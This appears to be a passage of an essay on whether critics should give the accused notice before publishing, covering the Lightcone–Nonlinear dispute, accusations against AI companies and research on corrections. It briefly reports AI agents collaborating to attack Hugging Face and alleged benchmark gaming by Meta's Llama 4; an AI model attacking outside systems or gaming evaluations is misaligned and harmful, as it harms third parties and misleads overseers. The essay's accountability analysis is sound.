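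Sending the contract would have taken minutes and changed Pace's description of the deal, but it would not have settled whether the deal was a good one. Brennan agreed that the arrangement surprised neither employee, but objected to Nonlinear's counting everything it spent on them as pay. About a quarter of what it spent on Chloe went on things she needed for her job, such as flights, a laptop and a phone, and a third went on rent, so she could not save that money or use it to leave.

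After the call, Pace summarized Nonlinear's side of the story and sent the draft to Emerson Spartz. He told readers that Spartz had emailed back "Good summary!" Nonlinear later revealed that Spartz had gone on to say that some points still needed clarification and that the draft contained dozens of claims Nonlinear could prove false. Nonlinear said many readers had taken the shortened quotation to mean that the founders accepted most of the story.

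Pace already had the email, so he didn't need more time to get this right. Spartz may well have thought that Pace had summarized Nonlinear's position accurately and that the accusations were false, but readers needed both halves of Spartz's answer to understand that.

Brennan found a few other mistakes, including the wrong month for Chloe's departure and a claim that she had risked jail by driving without a license, when the penalty was a $50 fine. Brennan considered such errors typical of a first-time investigator. Pace had readily admitted that he had little professional experience with this kind of work.

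### Why Lightcone refused

Habryka explained the refusal in a reply to Greenberg, who had criticized it in the comments. He guessed that the sources were afraid of lawsuits, calls to their families and attempts to get them fired. He thought publication would protect them, because someone under pressure can send a friend or employer a link to a public post. In his experience, a source is most vulnerable after the accused receives the draft and before it is published.

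The fear had some basis. Pace had published messages that Woods sent Alice after Alice left. As Nonlinear paraphrased them, Woods warned that if Alice kept attacking her, Woods would have to tell her own side, which would end Alice's career. Nonlinear considered this a fair warning to someone it believed was spreading falsehoods. Many readers saw it as a threat, and a former employee who received it could reasonably worry about what would come next.

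But Nonlinear had known about the post since September 1. It also knew who the sources were, as Pace had first heard their names from Woods. Another week would have lengthened the dangerous period from about six days to about thirteen. Lightcone could have limited the extra risk by telling Nonlinear that Lightcone would publish immediately if anyone contacted or threatened the sources.

TracingWoodgrains added that the sources had been talking about Nonlinear for a year and had spent months giving Pace information. Nonlinear said the sources had criticized it for a year and a half without retaliation. This is decent evidence against the sources' worst fears, such as stalkers. It is weaker evidence about how Nonlinear would react to a public post, which could damage it far more than private complaints. Nonlinear's December reply did include personal information about one source that Brennan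 thought it should never have revealed, and publishing quickly in September did not prevent this.

Habryka also relied on the exception in Jeff Kaufman's proposal for critics who fear retaliation. Kaufman's example was Zoe Curzi, who wrote about her own time at Leverage, whereas Pace was writing about other people's experiences for an organization with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year. A former Nonlinear intern said in the comments that he had more sympathy for victims who publish without waiting than for third parties, who can usually bear the burden better. But Habryka said that the sources badly wanted the matter to be over, and Lightcone had agreed on the publication date with them. Another week would have been hard on them too, even if Pace dealt with all the messages. Pace could still have asked the sources whether they would accept September 14.

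Habryka also opposed a week's delay because he expected it to use up about 40 hours of productive time. He argued that it is hard to concentrate on other work while people are lobbying you about an unpublished post. The delay would have added about 4% to his later estimate of 1,000 hours. One commenter suggested that Pace could postpone the post, stop reading Nonlinear's messages and let it prepare a reply to appear on the same day. Habryka answered that this would not satisfy Nonlinear, since Spartz was threatening to sue unless the post itself changed.

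More broadly, he worried that every investigator would face a series of reasonable-sounding requests like this one that together would stop most accusations from becoming public. He had once kept his own concerns about FTX largely to himself because he felt intimidated, and he considered that one of the worst mistakes of his career. He had also heard from people who meant to warn others about FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, but lost their resolve after talking to Bankman-Fried, even though he hadn't really answered their concerns.

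These are good reasons not to let an organization decide when its critics may publish. They apply less well to a single week with a fixed end. Greenberg said he would have given Nonlinear exactly one week to prove any claim false, then published regardless. His replication project similarly gives the original researchers at least a week to point out errors, but no say over whether the results appear. An investigator who is afraid of a charismatic founder could insist on receiving the evidence in writing.

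One of Pace's colleagues was not confident that Lightcone had made the right call, but disputed the claim that Nonlinear could not have delayed publication indefinitely. Nonlinear could have asked for a third week, but Lightcone controlled the website and had already refused one request.

### Whether the evidence was coming

Lightcone also had to guess whether Nonlinear had the proof it promised. Habryka later said that Pace was better placed than he was to judge whether the founders were bluffing. A commenter sympathetic to Pace thought a three-hour call was long enough for the founders to say which claims they rejected and describe what evidence they could produce. If Pace heard that description and concluded that the evidence would not change the main story, he had some reason to stop waiting.

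Other readers wondered why Nonlinear didn't simply list the claims it considered false. One thought this should take less than an hour, even if collecting the evidence took days, and that a list would have helped readers decide whether to suspend judgment. Nonlinear answered that it had taken hours to find, anonymize and explain the messages about the food, which concerned only a couple of sentences. It said it also had to check what it could reveal about other people.

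Both points have some merit. Nonlinear could have sent a short list on September 5 with Chloe's contract attached, which would have made it much harder for Pace to suspect a bluff. But Pace could have asked for that. An investigator who doubts that evidence exists can ask to see the two or three most important documents by the next day. If they don't arrive, that is a better reason to refuse more time than an impression from a phone call.

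### The threat to sue

The threat of a lawsuit did more than anything else to turn readers against Nonlinear. Habryka considered it an attempt at intimidation and was especially skeptical of Spartz's statement that the legal case was "unambiguous". One commenter wrote that the threat had reduced their sympathy for Nonlinear by about 98% and strongly suggested that Lightcone had been right to refuse the delay. Another, who had seen libel suits in other movements, called their effects devastating and thought that even most of those who sued had come to regret it.

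Pace wrote that he did not have nearly enough money to defend himself against the threatened libel suit. He warned that if people accepted libel suits, they might hear credible accusations only from teams that could pay for a defense, and he thought there was about one such team at the time.

TracingWoodgrains defended the threat as a legitimate last resort for people who believed someone was about to libel them and that they could prove it. Nonlinear said it had tried everything else first. It later decided not to sue, on the grounds that a lawsuit would increase the chance of an AI catastrophe.

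By these accounts, Pace and Habryka had refused the week before Spartz threatened them, so the threat can't explain their original decision. At most, it gave them a reason not to change their minds. They may have worried that giving in would encourage other organizations to threaten their critics. But they could have refused to negotiate over the threat and still looked at the evidence, since its quality didn't depend on how rudely Spartz had offered it. The threat also meant that any factual error might now be expensive, which was a reason to check more carefully.

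Most readers took Lightcone's side at first. *Effective Aspersions* reports that Habryka's answer to Greenberg was far more popular than Greenberg's criticism, and that support for the decision not to delay was the most common answer in an informal poll. The Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism also posted a message of support. A member later told TracingWoodgrains that they tend to support people who are going through something hard, or protecting others who are, without necessarily supporting all their methods.

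### What three journalists said

Habryka told TracingWoodgrains that no investigative reporter would consider the demand for more time realistic. They agreed to test this, so they wrote a hypothetical case together and recorded what they expected journalists to say. TracingWoodgrains then sent the case to journalists without naming anyone involved.

In the hypothetical, reporters have spent six months on an exposé. Their sources fear retaliation and want to know the publication date in advance. Seven days before that date, the reporters tell the group what they plan to allege. The group says several points are false and libelous, asks for another week and eventually threatens to sue. Someone close to the story then points out one error and, two hours before the deadline, offers inconclusive evidence against another claim.

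Three journalists replied to the question of whether to publish or wait, as *Effective Aspersions* recounts:

- Katie Herzog, a podcast host who used to write for *The Stranger*, would delay. She mentioned the risk of a lawsuit, but when TracingWoodgrains asked her to set it aside, she said that accuracy came first either way.
- Jesse Singal, her co-host, thought it depended on whether the group could show that the claims were wrong. He would press it for specifics, which it should be able to provide fairly quickly, and would not let it put off publication indefinitely.
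- Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic* called the request for more time a "judgement call" that turned on whether the group had already had a fair period for the allegations involved. She was firmer about the promise to the sources. She would be very wary of agreeing to a date in advance, because an investigation "isn't done until it's done".

None of the three advised publishing on schedule, but only Herzog clearly favored delay. Singal's answer comes closest to a procedure Pace could have followed, since pressing Nonlinear for specifics would have brought out the contract and the messages about the food. Lewis identified an earlier mistake, which was promising the sources a particular publication date. If Pace had promised them only some warning before publication, he could have given Nonlinear the week without breaking his word.

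This was a very small survey, and Herzog and Singal were TracingWoodgrains's employers, though neither knew which case the question was about. The hypothetical was also more favorable to Lightcone than the facts in one respect. In it, the reporters had already talked to the group several times to gather evidence, but Pace later referred to only two conversations with Nonlinear, the second of which was the call in the final week.

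### Why both sides cite the 14 weeks

Nonlinear had asked for one week to prepare its reply, but it took 14 weeks. Two weeks after publication, commenters began asking where the reply was. After four weeks, one of them was leaning toward thinking that Nonlinear had never been honest about its evidence, and that delaying publication "would have been playing into the hands of bad actors". Woods answered that the team was working on the reply full time and had already written more than 200 pages. The reply appeared on December 12 and was more than 70,000 words long.

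Lightcone's defenders can say that the promised week was never realistic, and Nonlinear's own account partly supports them. Nonlinear said it had told Pace that the call was far too short to rebut all the false claims, and that it had assumed clearing things up would take "at least a week", which is less definite than the request for one week suggests. If Pace had waited until September 14, he might have received part of the evidence and a request for more time.

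Nonlinear's defenders draw the opposite conclusion. If the accusations took 14 weeks to answer, a few days' notice was plainly too short. Because Pace didn't wait, readers spent those 14 weeks with his account and little from Nonlinear beyond some screenshots about food.

The 14 weeks are poor evidence for either view, because Nonlinear's task had changed. In September it had offered to show Pace enough evidence to correct his draft. After publication it was trying to win back thousands of readers, many of them hostile, so it answered almost everything and edited its answers for the public. Woods said she had never handled a public crisis before and would do it differently if she could. Even TracingWoodgrains called the long wait a major tactical error.

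The time it took to produce particular documents is more informative. Nonlinear posted the messages about the food within days, and Chloe's contract had existed since before she started work. A week would have been enough to correct some of the most damaging details, but almost certainly not to settle what life at Nonlinear had been like.

### What survived the reply

Brennan read the entire reply, including its appendices, and concluded that Pace and Woods largely agreed on what had happened and disagreed mainly about whether it was bad. Both accounts describe two inexperienced employees who depended on the same few people for work, housing, friendship and advice, and who received little of their compensation in cash. Brennan thought this predictably gave the founders too much control over the employees' lives.

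Brennan also found the reply unreliable in places. Woods often put quotation marks around her own paraphrases, which made Pace and Chloe sound more extreme than they had been. She attributed to Chloe a remark about paperwork that Pace had made for himself after talking to many people. Nonlinear said that it had always paid people on time, but its own screenshots showed that Alice's April stipend reached her account in mid-June and her May stipend in July. Nonlinear had sent the April payment on time, but a bank check seems to have delayed it. TracingWoodgrains had cited the same payment records as proof that some of Alice's complaints about late pay were false. So two careful readers formed different impressions of the documents Nonlinear produced.

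Nonlinear called the accusations almost entirely false, misleading or exaggerated. But it said it would no longer live with employees or use the same pay arrangement. Those changes fit Brennan's reading, although an organization might make them just to avoid another dispute.

TracingWoodgrains thought that Lightcone should retract the post and apologize, much as a judge would declare a mistrial. That seems excessive if the main outline is accurate, since people considering a job at Nonlinear had good reason to want that information. Brennan's conclusions are a strong reason for Pace to have published, but they don't show that he had to do so on September 7. If the main complaints held up after a 70,000-word rebuttal, another week of checking would not have undermined them, and it would have left fewer errors for Nonlinear to attack.

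Pace had decided it was best to share serious and credible accusations "early and fast", but he spent six months preparing them and hurried only at the end, when the accused had begun to answer. Habryka proposed that Nonlinear instead publish its evidence after the post came out. He promised that if the evidence disproved the core of the post, he would change his mind and draw attention to it.

When Nonlinear replied, Pace welcomed the documents it provided and said he would acknowledge anything he had got wrong. He then narrowed his plan, saying he would investigate the two or three claims that most contradicted his post and publish the results. Almost a year and a half later, TracingWoodgrains added a note to *Effective Aspersions* saying that Pace had never followed up with a reply. If Pace had accepted the extra week, he could have examined Nonlinear's evidence on those claims before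 he published his post.

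## How timing and proof worked out in allegations against large AI companies

Nonlinear took 14 weeks to answer its critics in full. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic can usually respond to a public accusation within a day or two, though proving what they say can take longer. Six cases from 2024 to 2026 show how much the value of asking the company before publishing depends on the accuser's evidence, which ranged from leaked contracts to a short statement with no documents.

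### OpenAI's exit agreements

On Friday, May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper published a story in Vox about the exit agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted its central passage. Piper wrote that she had seen the agreement. It barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

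Piper had the document her story was about, so OpenAI could hardly have changed her mind about its wording, but it could have told her whether it had ever used the provision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that question on X the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his post, in which he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He accepted that the provision should never have been in the documents and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". It is unclear whether Vox had asked OpenAI for comment before the first story.

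The following Wednesday, Vox published a second story testing Altman's statement about what he had known. According to Business Insider, it drew on unnamed former employees and more leaked documents. One document, which Altman had signed, was dated April 10, 2023 and set up the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. It gave the company very broad powers over that equity.

Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know about the provision, but not that he read it, because chief executives sign many documents that lawyers drafted. The threat to former staff is much better established, because Altman had confirmed that the provision existed. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) calls such a provision fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley and notes that staff had to sign quickly to avoid it. OpenAI told Piper that it was contacting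 former employees to release them from the ban on criticism and to promise not to cancel their equity.

A reporter can ask for comment before publication without handing over her evidence, as the BBC's guidance makes clear. If Vox had sent OpenAI every document beforehand, Altman could have written a more careful answer, and readers would have had no statement to compare with his signature. A reporter can instead ask, "Did senior executives know about this provision?", without revealing the signed paper, and get the same statement before the first story rather than after it. She also avoids showing the company documents that might identify her sources.

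### The voice called Sky

Three days after Vox's first story, the actor Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of releasing a ChatGPT voice, Sky, that sounded "eerily similar" to her own. Johansson had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. She said Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. By her account, he asked again two days before OpenAI demonstrated its new voices, and she had no time to respond.

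Fortune (2024) reports that before Johansson made her public statement, her lawyers wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI had created the voice. By her account, the company then "reluctantly" agreed to withdraw it. OpenAI announced the withdrawal on Sunday, May 19. It also published an explanation of how it chose its voices, which said that Sky's voice belonged to a different professional actress whom it could not name for privacy reasons. Johansson issued her statement on Monday. A separate Fortune article (2024) says OpenAI replied that evening that it had cast the actress before approaching Johansson and had never meant her to sound like Johansson.

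OpenAI had advance notice of Scarlett Johansson's complaint and answered her public statement within hours. But on Monday night, readers had only her account and the company's unsupported denial. The evidence came later that week, when *The Washington Post* interviewed several people involved in the casting and obtained documents from OpenAI, in a story reprinted by The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*. OpenAI had asked for actors who sounded between 25 and 45, with "warm, engaging" voices, and had not asked for a copy of Johansson. It had hired the actress behind Sky months before Altman first contacted Johansson.

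The date of the hiring is the most useful fact in the story, because if OpenAI hired the actress before Johansson turned it down, her refusal cannot have prompted a search for an imitator. But OpenAI chose which documents to share, and a casting call doesn't show why the company preferred one actress to the others who applied. Altman had also responded to the demonstration by posting the single word "her". Android Authority's *OpenAI documents show Scarlett Johansson’s voice wasn't copied intentionally for ChatGPT* (2024) reports that lawyers thought Johansson might still have a case.

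It is hard to blame Johansson for not knowing when OpenAI had hired someone else, because her lawyers had asked for the information that would have shown this. OpenAI could have sent them the casting call and the dated contract with the actress's name redacted. Johansson might then have complained about the resemblance without implying that OpenAI had copied her. An organization that withholds its best evidence when asked a precise question is partly responsible if the accusation goes too far.

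### An anonymous post about Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. The next day someone posted an anonymous accusation in Chinese, which Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* gives in translation. The writer claimed that Meta's model still performed far worse than the best open models after repeated training, and that company leaders had therefore suggested mixing questions from various benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, into a late stage of training. A model trained that way would have seen test questions in advance. The writer also claimed to have resigned in protest and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report.

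The anonymous post included no documents, and it was less definite than many readers probably noticed. It said that leaders had *suggested* using the test questions, but only implied that the team had done so. The writer also said they had "heard" that Meta's vice president of AI had resigned for the same reason, which was hearsay. A real insider could hardly have asked Meta for comment without revealing who they were, so readers can't judge from the lack of notice whether the claim was true.

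Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, answered the allegation on X within about two days. According to VentureBeat, he denied that Meta had trained on test sets and blamed the model's uneven quality on bugs in hurried installations. An unsupported denial like this is weak evidence that an allegation is false.

Outsiders also soon established that the model Meta had entered on LMArena's leaderboard, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, was not the one it had released to the public. In an April 8 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was a version customized to please human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the match-ups so that people could judge the answers themselves, promised to add the public version, and tightened its rules. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted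 by VentureBeat, called the leaderboard results "fake" because Meta had not released the model that earned them.

The leaderboard entry did not confirm the anonymous post's accusation that Meta had trained on test questions. Tuning a model to win votes doesn't involve giving it the answers to a test, and LMArena found no evidence that Meta had done that. At most, the entry made the accusation somewhat more plausible. If a company that trains on test questions is twice as likely as an honest one to enter a specially tuned model, then someone who had thought the accusation 10% likely to be true should have raised that to about 18%.

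A better way to investigate was to test Llama 4, which anyone could download, on new questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in the benchmarks. If its scores fell sharply, it had probably been trained on the old questions. Researchers could run this test without Meta's cooperation or the writer's name. A sharp drop still wouldn't show that managers had ordered anything, because test questions also leak into training data by accident from public websites. Evidence of an order would have to come from Meta's internal messages or a witness willing to answer questions.

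### The OpenAI Files

Other critics have worked almost entirely from what was already public. On June 18, 2025, two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released a long report called the OpenAI Files. According to Fortune (2025), they billed it as the "most comprehensive collection to date" of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, culture and leaders. The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), says the report documents hundreds of sources covering a decade.

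It is unclear whether the watchdogs asked OpenAI for comment or whether OpenAI answered. This matters little for much of the report, because readers can follow public sources to the originals, and the watchdogs can find and print any replies OpenAI has already made. A compiler should at least include those replies. A summary of the exit agreements that left out Altman's claim that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity would mislead readers even if every quotation in it were accurate.

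The hundreds of sources may also provide less independent evidence than they seem to, since ten articles about one boardroom argument may all rely on the same two people who were in the room. The watchdogs were also collecting concerns, much as Pace had searched for negative information about Nonlinear. Readers would learn more about OpenAI from a file compiled with the same effort on one of its rivals than from another hundred entries in this one, though compiling it would be a lot of work for two small nonprofits.

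The report described itself as documenting concerns, but the press release accused Altman of having lied repeatedly. A public record can show that a statement was false, but it seldom shows what the speaker believed at the time. Although the watchdogs may have had good grounds for the accusation, this was the part of their work where asking OpenAI would have been most useful.

### The terms outside evaluators accept

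METR, the evaluator that OpenAI's dismissed researchers had dealt with, makes agreements with the companies it studies, so it can see evidence that the watchdogs could not have got by asking a press office. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI asked METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research to analyze what the agents had done. Fortune (2026) reports that the two groups published their 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says the material they worked with included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts showing the agents' reasoning.

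In return, the investigators agreed to limit what they studied. Redwood Research says the agreement covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the attack. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. Nearly all the data came from one week in July, although OpenAI had publicly described related events before and after that week.

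The excluded questions are the ones most likely to embarrass OpenAI's managers. A reader who sees "independent investigation" may assume that somebody checked whether the company had been careless, but nobody had agreed to do that here. Redwood was open about this limit, and such openness is readers' main protection. A narrow report that states its limits near the top is far more useful than a vague one, but neither OpenAI nor its critics can fairly cite it as a verdict on the company's safeguards.

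OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators told readers that, except where noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This assurance is helpful because the investigators had seen what was removed, but it covers only what was important to their conclusions. A passage about a failed safeguard, for example, might matter a great deal to the public but not to a report about how the agents collaborated.

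OpenAI used METR and Redwood's investigation as one basis for its own account, but METR and Redwood did not see that account before it came out, so they could not warn readers about any mistakes in it. A fairer arrangement would let each side read the other's draft for a few days and publish a short response. OpenAI could still control its own text, just as the investigators controlled theirs apart from the redactions.

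Earlier in the year, METR had set out fuller terms for a study of several AI developers, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies could remove or anonymize any of their non-public information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgment was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

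METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, describing this as "a notice rather than a request for approval". It made only minor corrections and additions in response. This is almost exactly what Jeff Kaufman recommends to forum critics. A week's notice is easier to give when the companies have known about the project for months and have supplied much of the evidence. Unlike Lightcone in 2023, METR also had no frightened former employees waiting for it to publish.

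The most worrying term is that any company could withdraw partway through, for any reason. Suppose ten companies join a study and three of them have serious problems. If two of those three leave because the evidence looks bad for them, the published findings cover eight companies, and the rate of serious problems appears to be one in eight instead of three in ten. An evaluator can reduce this danger by agreeing at the start that it will name any company that withdraws and say at what stage it left.

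An evaluator with no power to demand records has to consider, every time it asks for better terms, that the company might refuse to take part at all. Critics therefore shouldn't assume that a polite report is a corrupt one. METR has also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote itself, including passages Anthropic intended to redact before publication. This lets an outsider say whether the redactions are misleading, but Anthropic chooses what goes into the report. The reviewer may spot a weak argument and still not know about a test that Anthropic left out.

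### A judgment with a thousand signatures

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, writers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI yet "races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its interests. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, counted more than 1,000 signatories by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

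The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says in its newsletter that it led the statement, but its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that CAIS "joined" a coalition in signing it. The difference is small, but it matters because readers of an accusation with a thousand names on it need to know who checked it and who will correct any errors.

The words "not a safe AI company" express a judgment, and Anthropic could not disprove it with a document. Other parts of the statement can be checked. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the charges that CAIS made alongside it:

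- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anyone can compare the policy before and after February, and can look for a public announcement to decide whether "quietly" is fair. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so readers can also see what the company told investors about the danger. Lobbying is harder to check because much of it happens in private meetings. Anthropic might say that it wanted to repair a badly drafted bill, and its letters to legislators could support or undermine that claim. Before signing, somebody should have asked the company which changes it had sought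 and why, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

The signatures add less evidence than their number suggests, because a Fields medallist or a novelist probably knows about Anthropic's lobbying from the same articles as everyone else. They do show that the judgment isn't confined to one faction. The signatories included people who want to halt advanced AI and people who want to build it as fast as possible, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that they "disagree on almost everything". That range is a reason to take their opinion seriously, though it shouldn't make readers more confident about what Anthropic said to legislators.

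Some of the signatories had been involved in earlier disputes about notice. Emerson Spartz of Nonlinear signed three years after he failed to get one more week from Lightcone. Geoffrey Miller, who had argued during that dispute that amateur investigators should meet journalistic standards, also signed, as did Connor Leahy, a co-founder of Conjecture, which Omega had accused of misrepresenting itself. They may well have thought, reasonably, that an opinion about a trillion-dollar company's published policies needs less warning than an exposé of a small nonprofit.

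The organizers had a good reason to publish when they did, because people were about to buy the shares and some would have wanted to hear the criticism first. But the date of a share offering is known in advance, so the organizers could have sent Anthropic their factual claims a week earlier and still published on November 18. Lawyers also tend to tell companies to say little in public around an offering. This may have made Anthropic slower to answer than usual, so silence that week would have been poor evidence of guilt.

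By November 28, an Anthropic spokesperson had told Nolan that the company sought a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. This defense of Anthropic's purpose and the charge that the company is unsafe are both too general to help a reader decide whether the February changes were justified. The reader would need Anthropic to explain why it gave up the commitments, and the critics to say what a responsible company in its position should have done while its rivals kept going.

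### When notice matters less

A writer can reasonably quote a contract or published policy without waiting for a reply, because the accused know little more than she does about what it says. They may know more about why somebody wrote it or who knew about it. A critic working from public records can therefore mark each claim in her draft about knowledge, motive or private conduct, and send the company only those. For the OpenAI Files, this might have meant sending a page of questions instead of a draft of the whole report.

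When a company can answer within hours, readers who see the accusation are more likely to see the answer too. OpenAI's reply to Johansson was in the news the next morning, and few seven-person nonprofits get coverage that quickly. But none of the quick answers in these cases came with proof. Altman's was open to challenge within days, and Meta's was a denial that nobody could test. Documents did support OpenAI's reply about Sky, but the public did not hear about them until later that week. For a question about a single record, two or three days is probably enough time for a large company to reply.

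Critics have the least need to notify a company before publishing a judgment about its known conduct. Requiring a warning before anyone calls a company reckless would mostly protect powerful companies from opinions. But if the judgment depends on a fact the company disputes, such as the purpose of its lobbying, the critic should ask the company about that fact before publishing.

These arguments rest on six well-known cases picked for variety, which cannot show which practice causes better outcomes. A reporter with a leaked contract may feel less need to ask for comment and is also more likely to be right, so a comparison could attribute her accuracy to her timing when it came from the contract. The cases also leave out accusations that a company disproved privately before publication, which are the clearest successes of advance notice.

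| Case | Main evidence | Company asked first? | First answer | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vox on OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | Leaked documents | Unclear for the first story | Next day | OpenAI released former staff from the ban on criticism; what Altman knew is unsettled |
| Johansson on the Sky voice, May 2024 | Two offers and a resemblance | Yes, through her lawyers | Same evening | OpenAI had hired another actress months before it approached Johansson |
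| Anonymous post on Llama 4, April 2025 | The word of a claimed insider | Probably not | Within about two days | Meta had entered a customized model on a leaderboard; this did not settle the test-data claim |
| The OpenAI Files, June 2025 | Mostly public records | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the entry; the report gathered many separate claims |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | OpenAI's internal records | Yes, OpenAI requested the analysis | OpenAI's own account, the same day | The analysis covered the agents' conduct; the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards |
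| The MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Known conduct, with no documents attached | Unclear | A general defense in the press by November 28 | "Not safe" remains a judgment; the dispute over lobbying turns partly on private records |

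## Weighing the cost of haste against the cost of delay

If readers stopped believing a false accusation once they saw it corrected, publishing too early would harm the accused only until the correction appeared. Psychologists have tested for decades whether corrections work this way, mostly using invented politicians and made-up headlines, and the results are more mixed than the best-known experiments suggest.

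### Whether a later answer repairs the damage

In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people newspaper headlines about strangers. Some headlines accused the person outright ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), some posed the accusation as a question, some denied it, and some were neutral. *There was not, they did not*, a later article on how people remember denials, reports that readers thought worse of people in the questions and denials than of people in neutral headlines, and that a question or denial could do as much damage as an accusation. So a post that only asks whether a lab ran its March test may do the lab more harm than the author intends.

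Wegner's readers saw only a headline. A correction that explains what was wrong can do more, but it may not undo all the damage. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which people stopped believing a damaging claim but kept some of the bad opinion it had given them, even when the correction came immediately. *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2018) describes one of these experiments. One group read an article containing a false claim about a candidate, followed by a correction. A second group read the article without the correction, and a third saw neither. The correction eliminated belief in the claim, but people who had read both still rated the candidate lower than those who had read neither.

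Thorson's dissertation, also titled *Belief Echoes* (2014), gives two explanations. The first is emotional and mostly unconscious, in that the bad news makes a stronger impression than its correction. The second is that people accept that the claim is false but reason that, because someone made it, other bad things about the candidate are more likely to be true.

Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, got a similar result with mock social media posts. Their two online experiments had 437 and 517 participants in the main analysis. Each participant read about many fictional candidates, some accused of misconduct and then cleared, others never accused. Participants rated the cleared candidates lower than those never accused, with an effect size of 0.56 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second.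 After two days the effect size was 0.27. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Participants were also less likely to choose a cleared candidate over one who had never been accused.

Forgetting doesn't seem to explain this, because the effect on ratings remained when Cohen and colleagues looked only at cases where the participant later recognized both the accusation and the refutation. A reader can apparently remember that someone was cleared and still like them a little less.

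Across the wider research, the average lasting effect of misinformation after a correction is much smaller. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of r = −0.05, which was barely statistically significant. A correlation that size accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's answers. It isn't directly comparable with the figures from Cohen and colleagues, who compared each person's ratings with that same person's other ratings, a design that can produce larger effect sizes. Still, corrections work sometimes, but not always.

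Some researchers have found no lasting damage. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) told participants 27 things about a man named John, most of them dull and one a piece of bad behavior that they later retracted. In two of three experiments, participants discounted the retracted claim entirely. The researchers also point out that Thorson's lasting effect appeared only when the politician belonged to the party the reader opposed. Retracted claims may do lasting damage mainly when they fit what someone already suspects. For instance, a false story about Anthropic might have more lasting influence on a forum reader who has long thought the company reckless than on one with no opinion.

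The experiment closest to a professional dispute is also the most encouraging for the accused. In *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015) told some participants that a university ethics committee had demanded the retraction of a scientist's article. Some of these participants later learned that none of the allegations had been confirmed and that the article would stand. On a scale from −5 to +5, people who heard only the accusation rated the scientist −0.28 on average. Those who also heard about the exoneration rated him 1.85, and those who never heard the accusation rated him 1.63. In a second study, with a fictitious scientist, exoneration again restored his standing.

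### When the correction comes

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed 2,683 participants 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media. Different groups saw a "true" or "false" tag just before, alongside or just after each headline, and a control group saw no tags. A week later everyone rated the headlines again without tags. Tags shown afterwards cut misclassification by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside. Tags shown beforehand increased it by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced it by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues suggest that the late tag worked like feedback on a quiz, which people remember because they have just committed to an answer.

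This finding is weak evidence against printing the accused's reply in the same article as the accusation. Much of the advantage of late tags came from true headlines, which people became more willing to believe. For false headlines, tags shown afterwards lowered belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and tags shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, a difference that was not statistically significant. Every participant in the "after" condition also saw the correction on the very next screen, whereas the accused usually complain that their answer comes weeks later, when most readers have gone.

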